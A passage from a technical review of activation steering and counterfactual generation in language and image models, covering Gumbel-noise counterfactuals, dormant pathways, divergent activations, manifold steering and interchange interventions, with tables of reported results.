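| Line, in the order good, awful, fine | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Separate noise for each model | 60% | 30% | 10% |

All four samplers produce the same words equally often, both before and after steering, so we can't tell which is right from sampled text, however much we collect. Oberst and Sontag made this argument with a similar example of four outcomes. The last row is the fresh draw we started with. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) treats the outcome under each setting of the causes as a separate random variable. If these variables are independent, knowing what happened under one setting doesn't help us predict what would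 have happened under another, and a fresh draw is a valid counterfactual.

Oberst and Sontag require counterfactual stability. Under this requirement, another word can't replace the observed word if steering multiplies the observed word's probability by at least as large a factor as the other word's. This rules out both rows that allow "awful". Gumbel noise always satisfies the requirement, but so do other mechanisms. If we only know the probabilities before and after steering, the chance that "fine" would have become "good" could be anything from 20% to 100%. Stability narrows this to between 40% and 80%, and Gumbel noise gives 44%.

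Haugh and Singal also doubt that stability is always desirable. In their example, a treatment known never to harm anyone changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For a patient whose untreated outcome was "better", stability still permits "bad" under treatment, because "bad" kept its probability while "better" lost some. Gumbel noise gives this impossible result a probability of about 6%. They therefore prefer to calculate the highest and lowest answers that admissible mechanisms allow. Lorberbom et al. (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, instead train a mechanism to give estimates with low variance. Low variance is convenient, but it is no reason to think that the mechanism is the true one.

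Ravfogel and colleagues accept that Gumbel noise isn't the only possible choice. Besides stability, they defend it with a theorem about a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed value, every option receives independent noise of the same kind, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses among more than two words this way, the noise has to be Gumbel. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't explain why a language model should choose as Thurstone thought people do. On that point, Ravfogel and colleagues appeal to precedent and simplicity, and call Gumbel noise a natural first step.

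Language models are easier than patients in one respect, because their sampler is software. Whoever runs it can look up how it turns random numbers into words, or choose a Gumbel sampler. This settles the counterfactual for that program. But two companies could run the same model with different samplers, and the same steering vector would then have a different effect on the same review, although no user could tell the two services apart. A claim about what steering does to a particular text is therefore safer if it holds when the sampler changes. Chatzi and colleagues tried one such change and found that, with the line method, replaying the noise still kept answers closer to the original than fresh noise did, but less close than with Gumbel noise.

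### Keeping the words or keeping the meaning

Replayed noise favours the words chosen last time, whatever they mean in the new context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a text adventure in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. To test whether the player would also have hidden from a lion, the same noise is replayed in a lion scene, where option 2 means facing the animal. The noise favours the token "2", so a cautious player becomes a reckless one. Ordinary text doesn't have labels that change meaning like this, but the noise is still tied to words rather than to facts about the person described. Pona and colleagues report that a biography replayed after gender steering lost its subject's profession.

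Their alternative is to classify what the original output meant, for example as cautious or courageous, infer the noise behind that meaning, and draw an output that fits the resulting counterfactual meaning. This needs only samples from the model, not its logits. In a game and on two kinds of open text, it kept the meaning more consistent than token-level noise did. But somebody has to choose the categories. If "profession" is the chosen meaning, the method is meant to carry over the profession and let the employer, the city and the wording vary, so it can't show whether steering would have changed those.

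Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, avoid the sampler altogether. They encode a whole biography of up to 64 tokens as one vector, edit the vector, and have a trained network turn the result back into text. If $\mathrm{enc}$ is the encoder and $f$ the edit, the counterfactual of a text $s$ is

$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big)$$

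The unedited part of the vector must now carry everything else about the person, as the noise did before. The edit usually worked. After it, human readers judged 82% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 3%, and 86% of the men's to be about women, up from 10%.

Converting the vector back to text is less reliable. Avitan and colleagues checked this step by reconstructing texts from unchanged vectors, which amounts to a composition test. Reconstruction often altered numbers and places. It also made the texts blander, lowering their perplexity, a measure of how hard they are for another language model to predict, from 22.6 to 18.2. Perplexity was 18.3 when the gender was also swapped, so nearly all of the change came from reconstruction. In one example, a lawyer with a first degree from Emory and a law degree from Houston became a man with the two universities swapped, and it is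 impossible to tell whether the gender edit or the reconstruction switched them.

Comparing edited texts with reconstructed ones instead of the originals removes some of this confusion on average. In this comparison, changing women to men made words such as "developer" more common, and doctors changed to women often lost their title, with "Ms" replacing "Dr". These are probably real side effects of the edit. But they don't show what a steered language model would have written, because the text here comes from a separate model trained to decode vectors.

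### The same noise in an image generator

The random noise from which a diffusion model starts is easy to reuse, but reusing it isn't enough to hold the rest of the image fixed when the prompt changes. Suppose we generate an endoscopic image from a prompt that mentions a polyp, then another from the same noise with a prompt for healthy bowel. The two images diverge from the first step, while the overall layout is still forming, so the second differs in its folds, lighting and camera angle as well as in lacking the polyp.

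Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MedSteer*, keep the prompt as well as the noise, and edit activations instead. They first generate 50 images from each of two prompts that differ only in the condition, and average the activations to get a steering vector $v$ of length one for every layer and drawing step. Then they draw the picture with and without the edit

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,\max(h^\top v,\, 0)\,v$$

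where $h$ is the activation for one patch of the picture. Patches that don't point towards the condition stay as they are at that layer, so the edit concentrates on the polyp. At $\alpha = 1$ this would project the condition out. Pham and colleagues use 2.5, which overshoots: a patch with 2 units of "polyp" ends up with −3. At a strength of 2 only 51% of the edits succeeded, and at 3 the success rate fell back to 70%.

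They compared MedSteer with two methods that edit a finished picture by first running the diffusion process backwards to estimate its noise:

| Method | Polyp gone | Similarity of background (1 = identical) | Still dyed after dye removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play | 62.7% | 0.851 | 80% |
| h-Edit | 71.4% | 0.822 | 90% |
| MedSteer | 80.0% | 0.895 | 25% |

The last column comes from pictures of polyps that doctors had stained blue. The edit was supposed to remove the dye and leave the polyp. MedSteer also removed ulcerative colitis in 92.5% of cases and inflammation of the gullet in 95%, but these results have no background score because no tool could separate the diseased area from the rest of the picture.

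"Polyp gone" means only that a classifier no longer detected a polyp, so an unrecognisable picture would also count. Pham and colleagues describe everything other than the edited condition as identical by construction, but their own figures contradict this. The background similarity is 0.895, where 1 would mean identical, and their other background measure corresponds to a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. Both images start from the same noise, and the edit leaves other directions unchanged in the layers where it is applied, but it affects all the later layers and drawing steps. Some of the difference may also come from the tool that marked out the background.

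The MedSteer paper leaves re-prompting out of this table on the grounds that it produces different anatomy, so it doesn't compare how well the two methods preserve the background. The evidence on that point is indirect. A polyp detector trained on a few real images and 1,000 re-prompted ones reached an AUC of 0.908 on new images, compared with 0.976 when MedSteer images replaced the re-prompted ones. MedSteer's matched pairs presumably helped because the polyp was the main difference between the two images in each pair.

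MedSteer can start from the exact noise because the model generated the original image and the noise was recorded, so abduction is unnecessary. The edited image shows how the model would have generated this imaginary bowel under the edit, which is useful for studying the model or making training data. A real patient's endoscopy has no recorded noise. Someone would have to infer it from the image, using the approximations MedSteer was designed to avoid. SAE-Rad's X-rays fall in between, since they started from a real patient's token but from noise unrelated to the patient.

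## Whether steered activations resemble those the model produces itself

An edit can meet all three criteria while putting the network into a state that no ordinary input would cause. The result is still a true counterfactual about what the network would output with those activation values. But we know what an activation represents only from the inputs that normally produce it. If the edited activation is nothing like those that harmful requests cause, then the claim "had the model represented this request as harmful, it would have refused" is doubtful.

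Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered activation almost never exactly matches one produced by a prompt. That alone is no objection, because even a difference in the tenth decimal place rules out an exact match. The important question is whether the rest of the network processes the edited activation as it would an ordinary one.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can work for the wrong reason in a network with three hidden units. It turns a number $x$ into a hidden activation $h$ and then into an output $y$:

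$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, since it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues edit this network by activation patching, which copies an activation, or one component of it, from a run on one input into a run on another. For a direction $v$ of length one and an activation $a'$ from the other run,

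$$\tilde a = a + (v^\top a' - v^\top a)\, v$$

This is a clamp whose target value comes from the other run. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives:

| Edit | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None, input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| None, input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along the first and second units together | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last edit reads the input from the disconnected unit and uses the difference to switch on the dormant unit. It gives the right output for every pair of inputs and passes all three tests: patching an input's own value into it changes nothing, the output takes the requested value, and patching back restores (1, 0, 1). But the network never copies a number this way without the edit.

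The good patch, (1, 0, 5), is also an unusual activation, since the first and third units are normally equal. This doesn't matter, because nothing uses the first unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model. The model reads a sentence that names Mary and John, mentions John again, and stops just before the name of the person he gives milk to, which should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward units of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched those units for a direction that would switch the answer, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has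 a desired effect. They did the same in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer.

The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' logits each patch removed. At 100%, the names are level on average.

| Where | Whole activation | Direction found | Same, without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
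| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward units, one direction had a far larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, and most of that effect disappeared when the part that cannot reach the output was removed. The residual-stream direction depended much less on such a part. In a larger GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed where the model located landmarks, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions failed in the same way as the feed-forward direction.

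Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can lead researchers to reject a good direction. When they remove it from the third unit's direction in the three-unit network, only 20% of the direction's effect remains, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8.

Wu and colleagues' calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line that this part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one, and this restores the good direction's full effect. It also restores the misleading direction's full effect, because the single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and that direction is what remains in both cases. Without the rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than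 the good one does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions here, but not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the two directions' roles.

The objections about real models are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed GPT-2's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, and Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch could remove half the logit gap by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually carry the same signal, so three patches of this size would flip the answer. For the landmarks, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may only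 have learned to return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on any other pair.

The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search, they also changed about 4% of answers by intervening on the feed-forward units and 70% by intervening on the residual stream. They reject the word "illusion" because they regard a dormant pathway as a fact about the network's geometry. They are right about that, but the pathway doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers on ordinary inputs, which is what most people want to learn from a steered output.

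### How far edits move activations

Patching can create activations that no data can produce, although Wu and colleagues also write that this is impossible by construction. The patched activation (1, 0, 5) is one example, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such cases are typical. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this. Such a box contains every combination of its coordinate values, so patching single coordinates is safe only if the coordinates can vary independently.

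Grant and colleagues measure such divergence in real models by comparing a cloud of edited activations with a cloud of ordinary ones. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Their baseline is the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. They also tried other measures, including the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and the distance to a flat patch fitted through several neighbours.

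They tested three methods on Llama language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: ordinary steering, which adds a difference of averages; DAS; and reconstruction with an SAE. All three produced activations further from the ordinary ones than the baseline, and the SAE did this even when no feature was edited. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, measured the same effect with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of activations. For an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance between reconstructed and real activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. Adding the reconstruction error back removes the divergence caused by reconstruction and leaves only what the edit adds.

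### When the difference matters

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a claim if it doesn't change the output of the part of the network that the claim covers. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and the unusual part $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then $W(a + \delta) = Wa$, so nothing later can change. A divergence can also be harmless because later layers use only the sign of some component. Moving that component from 5 to 2 may create a combination of values that the model never produces itself, but the output stays the same.

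Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final answer can still alter an intermediate layer, which matters to someone studying that layer.

For the harmful kind, they construct a network that answers A if any of three hidden units is above zero, and B otherwise. From a four-number activation $a$, the units compute

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a_1 + 0.25a_2 + 0.5a_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4) \end{aligned}$$

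Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The steering vector from B to A is the difference of the averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
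| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering succeeds on both B inputs, but on the first it works only by switching on the third unit, which is off for every ordinary input. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the vector makes the network process a B as if it were an A.

Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest point between the two A activations, and the answer goes back to B. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the success. But the network doesn't classify that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), as A even though it is the average of the two A activations. The same correction would undo the second success, which used an ordinary unit. An average of ordinary activations need not behave like any of them, which is a problem for steering vectors built from averages.

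A divergence can also have no effect on the output until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a signal from the context that favours it. Without steering, the signal has to exceed 1.25 before the network answers C. The third unit also feeds into C, so a signal of 0.75 is enough for the first steered B. A researcher who tried only contexts with weaker signals would see the answer A every time and miss the problem. Ruling out such a divergence would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues admit is infeasible.

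They also offer a practical check, which is to find the ordinary activations closest to the edited one, isolate the part of the edit that those activations can't account for, and add that part to other ordinary activations. If no output changes, they count the divergence as harmless.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits used an unnatural route, so we can't tell whether a check like this works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by building the unnatural routes themselves. They add units to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, that compute

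$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ lies just above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any of their prompts. The added units are therefore silent on all those prompts and leave the models' answers unchanged. An edit that pushes $x$ beyond its usual range can switch them on. Switching them off again shows whether the edit's success depended on them.

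The prompts came from two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" to fit a word such as "king". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits, including DAS, patches of whole activations, and differences of averages at many strengths. In three of the four kinds of planted pathway, at least one neuron leaves its usual range. The fourth acts through 128 existing neurons that each stay within their usual range, so only their combination is unusual.

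Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the edited model with every feed-forward neuron in the layers after the edit clamped to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. If a steered answer leads by 5, the clamps cut this to 1, and ordinary answers typically lead by 4, the contribution is $(5 - 1)/4 = 1$. A variant first projects each layer's activation onto a flat patch fitted to its 30 nearest ordinary neighbours.

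The scores below are AUCs for identifying which successful edits needed the planted pathway. Chance is 0.5, and the ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | A neuron leaves its range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping to usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

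Distance from ordinary activations, the natural measure, was mostly worse than chance at telling edits that succeeded properly from those that succeeded through a planted pathway. The edits that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while succeeding properly often takes a larger one. Grant and colleagues' check scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

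The high scores in the middle column are not very impressive, since the detector tests for exactly what Liu and Chen planted. They describe these cases as sanity checks and the last column as the informative one. No detector worked reliably in the last column, and the best one scored only 0.55 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. The method also works only when the model chooses between fixed answers, and it clamps neurons only at the last token, so it doesn't yet apply to a whole steered essay.

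Searching for a direction makes the problem worse, because the search optimizes only for the right answer and so uses whichever pathway produces it most easily. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task mainly used those pathways.

In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits of any standard kind depended strongly on neurons outside their usual range, and at most 0.2% of those using differences of averages did. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its few successes on "is" and "are" depended strongly on out-of-range neurons. But in models with planted pathways, the same measure detected 80–94% of the cases where individual neurons were out of range and at most 2.6% of those where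 only the combination was unusual. So ordinary steering on these two tasks rarely seems to push single neurons out of range, but we don't know how often it creates unnatural combinations.

### Training edits to stay close

Grant and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty while DAS is learning its directions. For each patched activation $\tilde a$, they average the ordinary activations that have the values the patch should produce. Calling this average $c$, the penalty is

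$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde a - c\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\tilde a, c)$$

A patch meant to make a number "large" without changing anything else must resemble the activations of inputs where the number is large. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, a version of the penalty that covered only the relevant directions cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found with it transferred better to new classes.

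The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that closeness at the edited layer is the wrong thing to reward. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activations in the layers after the edit. In GPT-2 small, on the pronoun task, this cut the share of DAS successes that mainly used a visible planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With this second penalty, the version of DAS that had no access to the real signal succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

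### Following a curve instead of a line

Other researchers change the path that steering follows. In language models, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. If Monday were at (1, 0) and a day on the opposite side at (−1, 0), a straight path between them would pass through (0, 0), which does not represent any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steer around the loop instead. They ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", average the activations for each answer, and fit a smooth curve $s$ through the averages. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the averages for the first and last day, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ their positions along the curve, the two routes are

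$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. On the curved route, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight route, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to the question became more likely than any day.

To put a number on this, they fitted a second curve through the answer probabilities that the model produces without steering, and measured how far the steered probabilities strayed from it:

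| Task | Straight route | Curved route |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved route strayed about 2.8 times less on average than the straight one. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a natural sequence of answer probabilities, searching for activations that produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did, though for ages the match was only moderate ($R^2$ of 0.47, against 0.24 for the line). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a fitted curve when steering a model's predictions between bell curves with different averages.

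The method also worked on surfaces, in a model that had learned a grid of words from its prompt, and on a small video model of a car in a valley. Straight-line steering blurred the car and then made it jump, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill. These pictures are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between distances along the activation and output curves, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the car's "output" position from the same activations.

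Straight-line steering treats all of activation space as equally usable. Curved steering assumes that ordinary activations lie on a smooth curve or surface, and it requires knowing how the concept's values are arranged there. This is easy for days and ages, but Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work. Both routes also begin and end at the same points, so the curve makes no difference when changing Tuesday all the way to Friday. They also define steering as replacing the prompt's own activation with a point computed from averages, so steering a Tuesday to Tuesday would change the activation, which is a failure of composition. The details lost from the prompt's activation matter little when the output is a single day, but they could matter in a longer text.

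### Projecting back with a model of activations

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a shape. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, so that it learned to turn random noise into realistic activations. To correct a steered activation $\tilde a$, they rescale it, mix it with noise $\epsilon$,

$$z = (1 - t)\,\tilde a + t\,\epsilon, \qquad t = 0.5$$

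and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the steered meaning but look like an activation the language model could have produced. More noise allows a stronger correction but erases more of the original.

They tried this on 500 SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and had another language model judge the texts. At the same fluency, the corrected texts expressed the feature's label more strongly. Corrections also helped with vectors for personality traits and positive sentiment, mostly when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. This suggests that some SAE features fail to steer because the edit pushes activations outside their usual range, not because their labels are wrong. For an "evil" vector, the correction raised the highest usable coefficient from 2 to 3 at the same fluency, but that fluency was only 34 out of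 100.

The method assumes that its training text, a large sample of web pages, covers the range of ordinary activations. It also handles each token separately, so it could accept a series of activations that are each plausible alone but never occur together. Because it mixes noise into every activation, it alters even unsteered ones, which is also a composition error. This error raised the language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the diffusion model the clean activation as well, which could preserve more detail.

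Keeping steered activations ordinary can conflict with changing one thing at a time. Suppose the first coordinate represents a pacemaker and the second the size of the heart, and the two are equal in every ordinary activation. Setting the first coordinate of (1, 1) to 3 gives (3, 1). Projecting this onto the nearest ordinary activation gives (2, 2), which undoes half of the intended change and enlarges the heart. If few patients have both a pacemaker and a normal heart, the activation for such a patient should be unusual, and a method that makes it typical restores the correlation the edit was meant to break.

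## Whether later computation uses the edited value as intended

Suppose a train leaves at two o'clock for a two-hour journey, and somebody edits a language model's activations to change the departure time it uses to three. The model should now give the arrival time as five, but an edit that only made "five" more likely would produce the same answer. A second question can distinguish the two edits, such as when to leave home if the station is half an hour away. If the model uses three as the departure time, it should answer half past two, which an edit that only favours "five" won't produce.

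The later layers always compute from the edited activations, but the result may not be what should follow from the new departure time. To test this, we have to know what should follow, and for most of the things people steer, such as honesty, nobody has written that down. Shih and colleagues therefore chose a task with an exact rule.

### A state with a known next step

In their task, a model reads a series of moves and reports the position they lead to. One version is equivalent to handling a square card that you can turn by a quarter or flip over. The order matters, because turning and then flipping leaves the card in a different position from flipping and then turning. The card has eight positions, which three bits can describe. The first bit records whether the number of turns so far is odd, and the second whether the number of flips is odd. The third, the hidden bit, depends on the order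 of the moves. One way to write the rules is:

- A turn changes the first bit, and also changes the hidden bit if the first bit was 1.
- A turn back changes the first bit, and also changes the hidden bit if the first bit was 0.
- A flip changes the second bit, and also changes the hidden bit if the first bit was 1.

From (0, 0, 0), a turn followed by a flip gives (1, 1, 1), while a flip followed by a turn gives (1, 1, 0). The other version of the task uses the quaternions, which have the same first two bits but a different rule for the hidden bit.

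Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit, at layer 12, and left the text alone. If $\mu(s)$ is the average activation in state $s$, and $\tilde s$ is the same state with the opposite hidden bit, the edit is

$$\tilde a = a + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

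where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a small subspace $U$. They call this a rank-16 edit, meaning that $U$ has 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions. (As they describe it, $U$ comes from only four differences of averages, which can't span more than four dimensions. This hardly matters, because one dimension was enough in the quaternion version and two in the card version.)

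Suppose the text gives the state as (1, 1, 1) and the edit changes the hidden bit to 0. The next hidden bit should then depend on the move:

| Next move | From the state in the text | From the edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0 | 1 |
| Turn back | 1 | 0 |

An edit that only pushed the model towards answering 1 would get the first row right and the second wrong.

### Following the edited state

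On new examples, the model's next hidden bit followed the edited state 80% of the time in the quaternion version and 91% in the card version. With equally small edits in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time, which shows that random edits hardly disturb the model. But an edit that pushed a fixed answer could score far higher, because that answer would be right for at least half of the possible moves, so the other two controls are more informative.

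The move-swap control compares the model's answer with the answer a different move would have required from the same edited state. Where the two differ, the model followed the actual move about 79% of the time in the quaternion version and 84% in the card version.

The conflicting-continuation control replaces the averages with an activation from a single real occurrence of the edited state. Shih and colleagues chose occurrences where the next hidden bit was the opposite of the one the current move requires. If the activation carried its old continuation, the model would repeat it. Instead, the model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases. The hidden bit has only two values, so in the remaining cases the model could have either copied the old continuation or ignored the edit.

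The result also held in Mistral-7B, a model from another company, where 93% and 94% of answers followed the edited state. But in both model families, the original model scored about 50%, and so did a version fine-tuned on the same moves with only the final answers shown. The edit worked only in models trained to write down each state and use it for the next step.

In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct text up to the edit. When Qwen wrote its own text, they counted only runs that were correct up to the edit, which were 77% of runs in the card version and 46% in the quaternion version. The next state followed the edit 90% of the time in the card version but only 66% in the quaternion version, below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance. In the card version, about 86% of later states also followed the edit. Some of this persistence is expected, because once the model has written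 a state that follows from the edit, it can continue from its own text.

Shih and colleagues also found part of the route from the edited value to the next step. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the card version, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, but blocking four together removed about 69%.

### Steering vectors far larger than the natural change

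Here the edit clearly changes what the model computes from, but the researchers had trained the model to have a state they could edit. To find out whether ordinary steering does the same, they tested function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task.

In the first test, on the quaternion task, a steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the edit to the hidden bit. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace $U$, so it achieved this mostly by moving the activation in other directions.

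They then moved to ordinary language tasks, where they had no exact rule for what should come next. A prompt contained ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer showed the task. They asked whether adding the vector to the shuffled prompt recreates the activation that the correct prompt produces. If it does, copying over that activation should also work, and so should adding the vector scaled down to the size of the difference between the two prompts' activations.

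The table gives the gain in the right answer's log probability relative to a wrong answer's, as a share of the gain from copying the natural activation at every remaining layer. All edits apply only to the last token of the prompt.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
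| Function vector, usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, same length as the function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they had almost no effect, and neither did copying the natural activation at one layer. In Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the vector for turning the present tense into the past, so success there can't be evidence that the vector represents that task.

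The one-layer copy may have failed because the last token didn't yet contain much information about the task to copy. The researchers add the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the attention heads that supply them are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, assuming the heads are labelled in the usual notation. If this explanation is right, the vector still doesn't recreate a natural state at the layer where it is added, but the model could form one later.

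Shih and colleagues tested whether later layers turn the vector into a lasting representation of the task. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had formed such a representation, the vector's effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen or 18 to 25 of Llama.

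They also gave each model two arbitrary labels for its answers and swapped which label was correct. A vector that represented "the correct answer" should have favoured whichever label was correct. Instead, the part of the vector's effect that changed with the swap slightly favoured the wrong label in both models, and another part favoured the same label throughout.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They don't rule out a natural state spread over several tokens or layers, since copying one activation would miss it. The size of the vectors also doesn't prove that the edits work improperly, because an activation can be unusual in ways that later layers ignore.

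A steering effect can also last through a long answer because the edit is repeated, rather than because the model carries a state forward. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model to express less doubt by editing its activations at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. The share of sixth to tenth paragraphs that began with doubt fell from 41.8% to 0.4%, and the effect didn't fade later in the answer. But the edited activations left in the model's memory had little effect on the tokens after them, so most of the steering effect seems to come from each new edit.

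### Interchange interventions

The general theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Causal Abstraction* with a task that compares two pairs of symbols. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then checks whether the two results agree, but a network could get every answer right without working this way.

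An interchange intervention tests whether later computation uses the edited value as intended. For example, suppose the task is to answer yes when both pairs match or neither does. We run the network on AA BC, where only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. We then run it on AB CC, where the first pair doesn't match, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair into the AA BC run. The algorithm would now have two pairs that don't match, so the network should answer yes.

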